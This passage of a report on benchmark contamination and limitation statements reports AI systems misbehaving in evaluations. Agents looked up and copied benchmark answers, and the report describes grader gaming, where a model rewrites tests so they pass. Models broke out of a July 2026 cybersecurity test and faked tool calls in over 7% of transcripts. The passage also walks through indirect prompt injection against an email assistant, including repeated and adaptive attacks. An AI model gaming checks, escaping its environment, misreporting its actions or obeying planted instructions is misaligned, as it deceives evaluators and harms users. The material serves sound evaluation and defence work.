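Leaked solutions make scores too high. To look for them, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, and a separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number, and its answer included the line numbers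 of the change.

Contamination raises scores most on tasks with faulty tests, so the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model without inside knowledge almost always fails a faulty task, so *p* is close to zero and a leak can add up to 100 points on that task. On a fair task that the model would solve 80% of the time anyway, a leak can add at most 20. A developer that keeps the fixes out of its training data therefore loses points on faulty tasks that a less careful developer may get.

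GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem report doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. If all 31 successes came from information of this kind, they added 6.2 points to the model's score. Some may have been good guesses, and leaks could also have helped on other tasks, so the 6.2 points aren't an estimate of the full effect. Readers can't calculate the increase because OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks that each model recalled or its accuracy on them.

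Keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented most of this, because the fixes were on public websites before anyone turned them into test items. A secret benchmark built from the same projects would still have been open to the second of the five routes. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, although these cost more to produce.

For now, OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. When it questioned models about Pro in the same way, it found some contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. This is encouraging, but models can benefit from leaked material that they can't recite. OpenAI also reports no comparable audit of Pro's hidden tests, so its findings don't show whether faults in those tests make scores too low.

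### Answers found during the run

A model that never saw a benchmark in training can still find the answers while taking the test. This is acquired contamination, and it depends on the individual run. The same model may be able to reach the answers in one harness but not in another. Benchmark developers can't rule it out in advance because they don't control how others will run the test.

SWE-bench also had this problem. Models received the code with its version history, a record of changes to the project that could include the later fix. A model could look up the fix instead of working it out. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which blocking access to later changes lowered scores.

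The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, reviewed its own evaluations for such shortcuts. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, updated in December 2025, reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the others had published. Anyone comparing the published scores could have mistaken the effect of internet access for a difference between models.

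Web search matters most for agents built to look things up. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a paper from Scale AI, examines three benchmarks: GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). For about 3% of the questions, search agents found the benchmark and its answers on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent compared its wrong answer with the published one and switched. According to Scale Labs, agents often mentioned in their reasoning that they had found the question and its answer.

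The paper reports that when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by up to 20% for Humanity's Last Exam. If this means 20 points on the affected questions, which were about 3% of the total, contamination would add about 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points to the overall score. Even if the agents had copied the answer to every affected question, the increase couldn't have been more than about three points. An increase this small could still reverse a close ranking. Blocking one website also doesn't remove copies from others.

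*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) extends this work to six medical benchmarks, including sets of exam questions like those in the example. An agent may find the answer, the context of a question or just information about the benchmark. The researchers ran their main tests on Tongyi Deep Research, partly because they could see its searches, the pages it visited and its reasoning. If an agent hides these steps, an outside evaluator may be unable to tell whether it worked out a diagnosis or looked it up.

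The simplest remedy is to disconnect the model from the internet, but this can make the score too low. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, and in cybersecurity tests also to read documentation, as a human expert would. It now runs coding tests offline, but allows software installation and access to approved websites in cybersecurity tests. Being offline doesn't help if the answer is already in the test environment, so CAISI also suggests deleting version histories and other files that reveal solutions. Models can also break out of the test environment, as models taking a cybersecurity test did in July 2026.

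Evaluators can also tell the model not to look up answers. CAISI found that its instructions for one cybersecurity benchmark had not forbidden models from searching for published solutions, and has since clarified its rules. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control, because they work only if the model obeys them. CAISI recommends enforcing the rules by reviewing transcripts, using AI tools to flag suspicious runs and people to check them.

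A model can also cheat without learning anything about the answers, by editing the scoring program so that any answer passes. Angulo and colleagues call this grader gaming and treat it separately because the remedy is a more secure scorer. Cutting off internet access would stop a model from looking up a fix, but the model could still rewrite the tests that check its work.

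## What authors can know and disclose about contamination

Authors usually have only indirect evidence of whether a model was exposed to their items. Angulo and colleagues describe detection as a floor, because a check can find a problem but can't rule one out. The value of a clean result depends on the check, so a limitation statement should describe both.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training text for the benchmark's items. A common version breaks each item into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 words and searches for exact matches. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with public training data, uses a more tolerant method. When its program finds a matching run, it extends the match in both directions until too many runs fail to match, so it can still detect a copy with small edits. Rare runs count for more than common ones because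 a stock phrase is weak evidence of copying.

Only someone with the training data can search it for benchmark passages, and most leading developers don't publish theirs, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out. The result also depends on settings such as the length of the passages searched for. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, for passages from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Among problems long enough to contain a passage of the given length, 53% had a 15-word match and 35% had a 25-word match. Two developers who choose different lengths can therefore report different contamination rates for the same data.

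Exact searches miss reworded items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark items that only a search for similar wording flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several matched the training text in meaning. People can also leave a contaminated source out of the search. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word run with the training data. The team had skipped the source of these questions in its original check because it assumed the source contained only test material. Removing the affected questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model.

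A search that finds no matches supports a statement such as "No run of 13 words from our items appears in the training data we searched." It does not rule out translations of the items, the documents they were based on, or copies in data that nobody searched.

### Comparing scores on other items

Outsiders can compare a model's accuracy on public items with its accuracy on unpublished items or on rewritten versions of the public ones. They only need to be able to run the model. Unlike a text search, this check estimates how much contamination affects the score.

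The estimate is often imprecise. Suppose a model gets 90% of the 500 public exam questions right and 90% of 100 held-back ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.033

so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 points. If the two sets are equally hard, the authors can write that public exposure probably raised accuracy on the public questions by no more than about six points. They can't write that there was no contamination.

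Rewriting test questions takes less work than finding new ones, but it can miss a leak. In Singh's experiment, exposure to the questions still helped after they were reworded, so a model that does equally well on the original and reworded versions may have gained equally on both.

### Splitting items by date

If the items have dates, authors can compare the model's accuracy on those from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests that the older items were in the training data. Authors have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff, which they can't verify. Later rounds of training and access to web search also make the cutoff less meaningful.

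A drop in scores on newer items may have a cause other than contamination. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) warns that a model may simply know less about recent subjects. The absence of a drop does not rule out contamination either. The same paper cites research in which questions written or rewritten by language models showed no drop despite exposure. New items may also not be entirely new. Anand reports that similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems were online before the contest.

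*InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems, reports this check. It plots the average scores of six models on problems released from each year onward, and the scores change gradually, with no sudden drop. This is evidence against a leak concentrated in one period, but a leak that affected all years about equally would produce the same curves.

### Testing for traces of memory

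A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. Likelihood-based tests check whether the benchmark's items get higher probabilities than similar items that the model can't have seen. Testers need the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and usually a well-matched set of unseen items.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods of this type on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method gave false signs of training when the two sets differed in style. Another generates its own comparison items, but doing this well requires more text than a typical benchmark contains. The third gave similar scores to parts of a dataset that the model had trained on and parts it hadn't.

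*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a statistically stricter test based on the order of the items. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled orders was probably trained on the file. The test misses items that appeared in the training data one at a time or reworded.

When a likelihood test finds nothing, readers need to know what it could have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest exposed share of items that a test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

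*smallest share* ≈ 2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e* is the average difference in test score between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. For a 500-question exam, the smallest share is 22% if *e* is 0.5 and more than half if *e* is 0.2. With an *e* of 0.5, the test would miss a leak of 100 questions more than a quarter of the time.

The formula is optimistic when there are few items. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose how many items to test, the tests fell short of 80% in all nine cases. Outsiders usually can't measure *e* for a closed model either, but they can report the smallest detectable share for several plausible values of *e*.

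Testers without access to a model's output probabilities can show it the start of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest. Anand tried this on seven open models. Given the first 80% of each problem from a 2026 AIME contest, the models completed 6.2% exactly. They couldn't have memorized these problems, which postdate all seven models, but many AIME problems end in a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n." Given only the first 60%, they completed none exactly.

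This test can also miss contamination. Earlier research found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each problem. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it completed only 2.6%. Anand considers this consistent with hidden contamination but not proof of it.

### Why detection is fragile in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and their training can hide the traces that these tests rely on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods as part of the October experiment described in the previous section. They trained models on worked solutions to half the questions in each of six benchmarks and checked whether each method could tell that half from the other. They measured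 how often a method rated a random seen question as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%.

One standard method, based on the probability of the model's answers, scored about 75% at first. After the researchers gave the model a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, rewarding it for correct answers, the method's score fell to 61%, and with further training it approached 50%. But the contaminated model still benefited from the leak, averaging 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same stages without the leak.

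Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the detection method lost only about two points instead of 14. Detection was even harder when they contaminated models that could already reason and then did no further training. Almost all the methods performed close to chance, and the best averaged about 60%.

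The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for leading models. Still, reinforcement learning is a normal part of training, so a developer could unintentionally hide a leak this way. A clean result on a finished reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't contaminated. Wang and colleagues ask developers to release intermediate copies of their models so that outsiders can run the tests before the traces fade.

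### An audit by deletion, rewriting and noise

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (March 2026), Song, Yan and colleagues looked for contamination using only scores, without training data or probabilities. They had one copy of a model pass each question to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. They then replaced the first copy with one to nine copies that deleted information, reworded the question and added irrelevant text. They expected this to lower an uncontaminated model's scores, or at least not to raise them consistently.

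Between four and ten of the 12 models did better with damaged versions than with the faithful version, depending on the number of damaged versions. With one damaged version, 112 answers changed from wrong to right and 150 from right to wrong. With nine, 180 changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments together triggered recall of training material.

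There are simpler explanations. Nine damaged versions may together contain everything in the original, and reading a question in several wordings may help a model that has never seen it. If the damage made no difference, models would beat their baselines about half the time by chance, and they did so in 62 of 108 comparisons (57%). The audit used only 100 questions from one benchmark, so each score has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

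Some results also look like technical failures. One model scored 39% with the faithful version, 0% with three to seven damaged ones and 54% with eight. The largest gain, 26 points, came from a model that had scored 16% with the faithful version, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The audit adds a stress test that anyone with access to a model can run. To interpret the results, auditors would need to repeat the test with newly written questions. If scores rose just as much on those, the rise could not be due to memory of the benchmark.

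### Protective measures and their costs

Since detection is unreliable, benchmark developers also try to prevent contamination. Each measure blocks some of the five routes, and most make results harder to reproduce.

| Measure | Protects against | Leaves open | Cost to reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Training on marked copies, if developers filter them out | Copies without the string | None |
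| Private items | Training on the items themselves | Published sources, later leaks | Others can't inspect the items or repeat the test alone |
| Refreshed items | Leaks of old items, outcomes known before the cutoff | Familiar patterns, answers already online during the test | Scores on different editions aren't directly comparable |
| Published generator | Memorizing particular items | Answers that follow from the generator's code | Scores vary between sets of items |

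A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, uses the same canary in its public repository and its private items. A model that reproduces the string may therefore have trained only on the repository. To conclude that the private items had leaked, the benchmark's maintainers would need to show that the model's developers never had access to the repository, which is hard because it is public. Separate strings for the public and private items would give a clearer answer. A model that doesn't reproduce a canary may still have trained on the items.

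Private items can leak through testing. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by entering them into the web interfaces of closed models. Replacing the items with new ones doesn't stop a model from searching for answers, since a benchmark created in the morning can be online that evening. To make editions easier to compare, developers can publish retired items and repeat a few items from one edition to the next.

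Anyone can produce a fresh test with a published generator (a program or procedure for making new items), but the code may reveal the answers. In the July 2026 cybersecurity test in which models broke out of their environment, most of the agents had already worked out how the benchmark generated each task's answer, according to OpenAI. They could work this out from the benchmark's published code. A generator therefore needs something its code doesn't reveal, such as a secret random number for each test.

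### Who can state what

No single party knows everything about contamination. The benchmark's author can state when and where the items appeared, whether the answers appeared with them, what sources the item writers used and who has had access to the items. For the medical exam, the author would list the 100 questions that appeared online. The author usually can't say whether a particular model trained on the pages that contained them.

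The model's developer can search the training data and give the cutoff date. A statement that the developer "removed benchmark data" should specify the stage of training, because developers may clean the data for only some stages. Anand reports that Olmo 3's developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages but not from the first and largest one.

Whoever ran the test can state whether the model had web access, what files it could open and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. But transcripts are not always reliable. Investigators of the July 2026 incident estimated that models had deliberately faked tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts they examined. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report separately on boundary monitoring, which is evidence from outside the run that the model stayed in its environment.

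Benchmark authors often run the first tests themselves, so they can make two of the three statements. They can get the third only from the developer.

### A form with four fields

Angulo and colleagues have designed a form to accompany each published score. Its four fields are the results for subgroups, the elicitation budget, the contamination controls and regeneration. The elicitation budget is the prompts, tools, attempts and computing that the evaluators allowed. Regeneration is whether others can produce new items of the same kind. Contamination has a separate entry for each of the five types. The authors of the medical exam might complete it like this:

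| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | Causes 279/300, treatment 156/170, urgency 15/30, each with an interval |
| Elicitation budget | Named harness and version, one attempt per question, no tools |
| Direct contamination | Not controlled: 100 questions were online with answers |
| Derivative | Not controlled: the writers used published case reports |
| Temporal | Not applicable: no question asks about a later event |
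| Distributional | Unknown (not assessed): we did not test altered versions |
| Acquired | Not applicable: the model had no web access, tools or files |
| Regeneration | Not available: no published method for producing new questions |

Authors often can't find out whether a closed model trained on their items, so "unknown" is a valid entry on a disclosure form. Requiring a yes or no would push them to guess, and if they could leave the entry blank, readers couldn't tell whether they had considered the question.

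The reason for an "unknown" shows what could be done about it. "Unverifiable" means the authors have no way to find out, as with a cutoff date that only the developer can confirm. "Not assessed" means they could have checked but didn't. "Withheld" means they know but consider the answer confidential. Authors can test altered questions and review transcripts without the developer's help, so an "unknown" for distributional or acquired contamination usually means "not assessed".

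Authors could still write "unknown" everywhere and turn the form into boilerplate. The software that checks completed forms warns about this but accepts the form. Angulo and colleagues also suggest what to write when authors can't fill in another field. For example, if scores were still rising at the largest budget tested, the authors can say so, and readers will know that the score is a lower bound. If they can't publish a generator, they can give a date after which new scores will no longer be comparable.

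### What the audit of the form found

Angulo and colleagues sampled 41 documents to see how much of this information evaluators already publish, and included 38 of them: 12 system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and seven reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the form rated what each document disclosed about its first capability score.

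Of the 38 documents, two (5%) fully reported controls on direct contamination, and 21% at least mentioned them. None covered all five types. Among the same documents, 39% fully reported subgroup results, 13% the elicitation budget and 11% regeneration. No system card fully reported any field.

The coders often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement on the eight entries ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of these values are low because disclosure was so rare. For derivative contamination, the coders gave the same rating to 79% of the documents, but almost every rating was "absent", so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The audit therefore can't show whether the coders would agree on documents that do report controls for derivative contamination.

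Agreement on subgroups and acquired contamination fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance even on a measure that is less sensitive to rarity, so rarity doesn't explain the disagreement. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were over whether the entry applied at all. The published rates for these two entries are therefore uncertain. Depending on how one settles the disputes, the share of documents with full subgroup results could be from 14% to 51%, and the share with full reporting on acquired contamination from 0% to 45%.

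Angulo and colleagues reply that coding someone else's document is harder than completing the form, because authors know which harness and budget they used. This is a good answer for the elicitation budget, where the coders disagreed about whether documents identified the harness clearly enough. It is less convincing for acquired contamination, because authors also have to decide whether the model had any way to reach outside information. Angulo and colleagues accept this and have added a rule, but they wrote it after seeing the disagreements and have not tested it. They also have not yet studied whether authors complete the form consistently or whether readers understand it.

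Until someone does, the notes beside each entry are more useful than the status. One of the form's worked examples lists acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and people had reviewed the transcripts. But it records no boundary monitoring, so under the new rule the status should be "unknown". A reader can notice this only because the note lists the precautions.

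## A boilerplate paragraph rewritten with numbers

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an AI office assistant obeys instructions planted in incoming email, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In each of its 300 items, a user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's messages. One of the messages contains an instruction from a stranger, such as to forward the user's mail to an outside address. Every item is in English and has a single user request. Two hundred items are public, and the other 100 are held back. Software checks the log of the assistant's actions to see whether it followed the stranger's instruction.

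One model obeyed in 6 of the 300 items, so the authors report an attack success rate of 2%. That is a realistic figure. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people attacked 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The authors of the invented benchmark add one caveat:

> Our benchmark may not cover all scenarios, contamination is possible, and results should be interpreted with caution.

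### What a buyer learns from the caveat

A law firm is deciding whether to let the assistant read its mail and act without approval. It will accept a success rate of up to 3%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, notes that developers may choose between models on a single safety score. If the firm also relies on a single score, 2% is low enough for it to go ahead.

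The caveat gives the firm no reason to reconsider, because the firm can't tell from it which scenarios are missing, whether contamination would make the 2% too high or too low, or what caution would involve. The firm could say it had interpreted the results with caution whether it bought the assistant or turned it down. The authors could have been more precise, because they already had separate results for the published and held-back items, the design of the attacks, and logs of how people use the assistant.

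### "Contamination is possible"

The model obeyed in 1 of the 200 published items (0.5%) and 5 of the 100 held-back ones (5%). If the six successes had fallen on the 300 items at random, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.02 (Fisher's exact test), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is still thin, because moving one success from the held-back items to the published ones would raise that probability to about 0.10.

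Contamination would make this attack success rate too low, because a model that trained on the published emails may have learned to ignore those particular emails. The overall 2% also depends on how many items were published and how many were held back. With 100 published and 200 held back, the same two rates would have averaged 3.5%.

The held-back rate should therefore come first, with its error bar. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for small samples, runs from 1.6% to 11%. The usual textbook formula gives 0.7% to 9.3%, which is too low at both ends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for small test sets and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 2.2% to 11%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods using 15 to 100 yes-or-no results and found that Wilson intervals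 contained the true rate 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for ordinary *t*-intervals.

The firm's limit of 3% lies inside the interval, so the benchmark can't show whether the assistant meets it. Even with a perfect result, 100 items would barely be enough to show that, because the 95% upper bound would have been just under 3% if the model had never obeyed.

Contamination is only one possible cause of the gap, because the held-back emails may be more persuasive. Zarzecki and colleagues warn that two parts of the same benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction, even when they look like natural substitutes. Dividing the items at random helps but doesn't guarantee a match. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, randomly divided 1,000 tasks into public and private halves and tested 20 models. The gaps ranged from 0.8 points in favor of the private half to 9.6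 points in favor of the public half, and only one model did better on the private tasks. The same pattern would appear if the public half happened to get easier tasks. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for an audit, not as evidence of contamination.

Authors can check in advance whether the public and private questions are equally difficult. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, drew its public and private questions to be alike and confirmed the match by running 13 models on both. If a later model does much better on the public questions, there is good reason to suspect it was exposed to them. *GIM* (2026) made a similar comparison across 47 model configurations. Public and private results had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public items.

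The email benchmark could be tested on older models whose training data end before the 200 items were published. If those models also obey more often on the held-back emails, those emails are harder, and the 2% would be a fair average for the whole set. Until somebody runs this test, the 5% is the safer figure for a buyer, because training on the published emails is less likely to have lowered it. It could still be too low, because the held-back emails may resemble attacks that the model has seen elsewhere.

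### "Interpreted with caution"

The firm would know what to be cautious about if the paper described the benchmark's attacker, who sends one email containing an explicit instruction, doesn't find out what the assistant did with it and never tries again.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of such a description. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or buyer, who can plant content only in places that role normally controls. The attacker plants it before the assistant starts work and doesn't know exactly what the user will ask for.

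Their results also point to an attack that the email benchmark leaves out, in which a message misleads an assistant without ordering it to do anything. In one of their cases, a buyer in a dispute over a damaged item is owed $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. One defense, which detects and removes suspicious text, cut the success rate of attacks that directly stated a goal to 2.4%. Attacks that made false claims about the current state of affairs, such as the size of the authorized refund, still worked 12.1% of the time. The email benchmark should therefore be described as a test of explicit instructions.

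Real attackers can also send more than one email. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The ends of the error bar, 1.6% and 11%, give about 28% and 91%.

Tests with repeated attempts suggest that assuming independence exaggerates how much repetition raises the success rate. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports coding tests in which attacks on the model succeeded 0.3% of the time on one attempt and 10% of the time within 200 attempts. Independence would predict about 45% within 200.

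An attacker who only resends the same emails can raise an average success rate of 5% to at most 64%. If the same five emails always worked and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5%.

An attacker who learns what works can do better than 64%. Against one model, the strongest existing attack had a success rate of 11%, and attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model raised it to 81%. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which 839 participants tried to get malicious emails past an assistant's defenses. These emails succeeded 32% to 58% of the time against models whose attack success rates on existing benchmarks were below 5%.

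### "May not cover all scenarios"

Suppose the 300 items involve only the assistant's email and calendar tools. In logs from a trial of the assistant, these tools account for 55% of use, and the file and payment tools account for the other 45%. The bound for coverage gaps then runs from 0.55 × 5% = 2.75% to 2.75% + 45% = 47.75%, or about 3% to 48%.

This range holds only if attacks are spread across the tools the same way as ordinary use. An attacker who wants money will target the payment tool every time, and the benchmark provides no evidence about how often that would work. This condition has to appear with the range.

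For a firm that plans to use all four tools, the untested tools are the most important limitation. They leave a range of 45 points, while moving from the overall rate to the held-back rate adds only three. Including the error bar on the 5% would widen the range only slightly, to between 1% and 51%. Writing items for files and payments would therefore help the firm more than writing another hundred about email.

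### The finished statement

> The assistant obeyed planted instructions in 5 of 100 unpublished emails (5%; 95% interval 1.6% to 11%) and 1 of 200 published ones (0.5%). We recommend using the 5% figure because the model may have trained on the published emails, though the unpublished ones may also be harder. Testing models trained before the emails were published would help distinguish these explanations. Each attack was one English email with an explicit instruction, sent once by someone who saw no reply. If attempts succeed independently at 5%, at least one of 20 succeeds 64% of the time. We did not test attackers who adapt. We tested only the email and calendar tools, which account for 55% of logged use. If attacks were spread across tools in the same proportions as ordinary use, the overall success rate would be between 3% and 48%. Testing the file and payment tools would narrow this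 range.

With this information, the law firm might switch off the file and payment tools, require approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address, and ask the seller for a test with repeated attempts.

The statement does well on most of the tests for a specific limitation. It names the affected claims: the rates for new emails, for persistent attackers and for the whole product. It gives a cause for each problem and notes that the first cause is uncertain. Readers can tell that the first two problems make the 2% figure too low, and that the untested tools could put the overall rate above or below 5%. The numbers are specific to this evaluation, so another team couldn't reuse these sentences in its own paper.

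The rewritten paragraph is weakest on attackers because it gives no estimate for those who adapt, and its 64% still rests on an assumption. Sending each held-back email 20 times would take 2,000 runs and replace that figure with a measurement, which would improve the paragraph more than any rewording.

The figures also differ in how much they depend on assumptions:

| Figure | Status | What it depends on |
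|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 and 1 of 200 | Measured | The software correctly recognizes when the assistant obeys |
| 55% of use | Measured | The buyer's staff use the tools as people did in the trial |
| 1.6% to 11% | Bounded, with 95% confidence | The held-back emails are a fair sample of such attacks |
| 3% to 48% | Bounded | Attacks follow ordinary use, and the 5% is exact |
| 64% | Assumed | Every attempt has an independent 5% chance |

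The description of the method should also include whether the assistant finished its ordinary work and which harness it ran in. An assistant that stops early has fewer chances to follow a planted instruction. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an attack success rate of only 3.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *INFUSE*, a benchmark of planted instructions for command-line agents. They warn readers not to take this as robustness, because a spending cap had cut the model's runs short. The harness can also change the result. When they repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22% worked again.

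### A published limitation

*MCP-Atlas* tests whether models can find and combine the right software tools, and allows each model at most 100 tool calls per task. In a short paragraph of the limitations section, Bandi and colleagues explain that some failures come from this limit "rather than from model capability", especially on long tasks where a model has to recover from tool errors. They expect a higher limit to "shift absolute numbers upward" but report that it "has not been shown to change relative rankings in internal tests."

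In three sentences, Bandi and colleagues give the cause of the error, its direction and the kind of task it affects most. The remedy is also clear, since anyone with the public tasks can raise the limit and run them again. Most usefully, they separate two uses of the score. A company that wants to know how often a model will succeed should treat the pass rate as somewhat too low, while a company choosing between models has less reason to worry about the error. By contrast, their paragraph on language says that all the prompts are in English and that other languages are out of scope, which would be true of many benchmarks.

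In the paragraph on tool calls, Bandi and colleagues attribute only "a small number" of failures to the 100-call limit, although they diagnosed about 6,900 failures and could have counted how many reached it. The remark about rankings is also ambiguous, because "has not been shown" could mean that the tests found no change or that they were too small to find one.

A count of the failures caused by the ceiling would let readers check whether it affected the ranking. The top two models passed 82.2% and 79.1% of the tasks, a difference of 3.1 points. The second model failed 20.9%, so the ceiling could explain the whole gap only if it caused about 15% of that model's failures (3.1 / 20.9) and none of the leader's. If it caused only 1% or 2%, it can't have changed which model came first.

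## What authors disclose and whether readers use it

Few papers on language processing had a limitations section until conferences required one. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 16,067 of these sections from papers at ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. While the section was optional, fewer than 10% of papers included one. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the requirement, 97.8% did, and by EMNLP 2025 every paper did. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, only 45 had no discussion of limitations anywhere.

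They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the contents into 40 types of limitation and 10 types of other material, such as plans for future work. They also coded 150 sections by hand. Their labels matched one another's only moderately (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the model's labels matched theirs about as well. The broad trends are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

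### More topics in the same space

Since the requirement began, the median limitations section has stayed between 138 and 150 words, while the average number of topics per section at EMNLP rose from 2.49 in 2022 to 3.02 in 2025. Median length divided by average topics therefore fell from about 55 words per topic to 46, and some of those words go to future work and other material. At ACL in 2020, the few authors who volunteered a section covered an average of 1.63 topics in about the same length, or roughly 87 words per topic.

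Even 46 words can be enough to be specific. The rewritten paragraph about the email assistant covers three limitations in about 150 words, so a section of typical length has room for specific statements. It is harder to tell whether authors write them, because Thaeprasit and colleagues counted topics and did not rate how specific each statement was.

Scope is the most common topic, rising from about 30% of sections in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Authors most often mention the sizes or families of models they tested, then the kinds of tasks and the languages. These are coverage gaps, but an author who writes "we tested only small models" has not estimated how much the gap matters.

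Contamination comes up in only about 2% of the ACL sections. This is low, given that most of these papers test models on somebody's data, even if many do not introduce a benchmark. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, 95% of papers printed "contamination is possible", but in this field failing to mention contamination is the more common problem. In 24% of the cases where authors do mention it, the next statement describes an attempt to reduce it, twice the rate expected if the statements in each section came in random order.

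### Similar lists and soft landings

Thaeprasit and colleagues tested whether authors in different research areas report different limitations. They compared 29 areas on 40 topics, and only 32 of the 1,160 area-topic pairs differed significantly from the average. Papers on machine translation, for example, mentioned reliance on automatic metrics 2.8 times as often as expected. The researchers describe the lack of significant differences in the other 97% of pairs as field-wide homogeneity.

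The 97% probably overstates the similarity. The comparison covered 6,742 papers, or about 230 per area, and the researchers set a strict significance threshold because they made so many comparisons. If a topic comes up in 2% of papers, an average area should have about five papers that mention it. The difference would be significant only if about 14 did, so the test could miss many real differences. Two papers can also share a topic without sharing a limitation, as when one team tested only English and another only Vietnamese. Still, when the researchers tried to group areas by the limitations they report, about 88% of papers fell into a single cluster that closely resembled the overall average, which is further evidence of similarity.

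Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors write immediately after a limitation. When the next statement was not another limitation, it concerned future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the order had been random. It was a justification, such as a lack of computing power, 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% in random order. They call this pattern the "soft landing" because the second statement may soften the first. An example would be "We tested only English, but we plan to add other languages."

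When authors admit that their method performed poorly in some respect, they also state strong results directly before the admission 23.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% when the statements are in random order.

The researchers caution that the order of statements cannot show what the authors intended. Following a limitation with future work can even be good practice. The last sentence of the email statement, "Testing the file and payment tools would narrow this range", does this and helps readers because it specifies what would remove the problem. A section that contains only future work is worse. In 2025, 90 papers had sections that stated no limitation. Some proposed to extend the research to new settings without acknowledging that those settings were untested.

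The study also cannot show that the requirement changed what authors write about. Scope overtook methodological problems as the most common topic at EMNLP 2022, when the rule took effect, but large language models were spreading through the field at about the same time. Researchers who could not afford to test the largest models had a new limitation to report. The earlier sections were also voluntary, and the researchers who chose to write them may have differed from those who did not. Thaeprasit and colleagues also note that their data capture "what is said rather than what is true".

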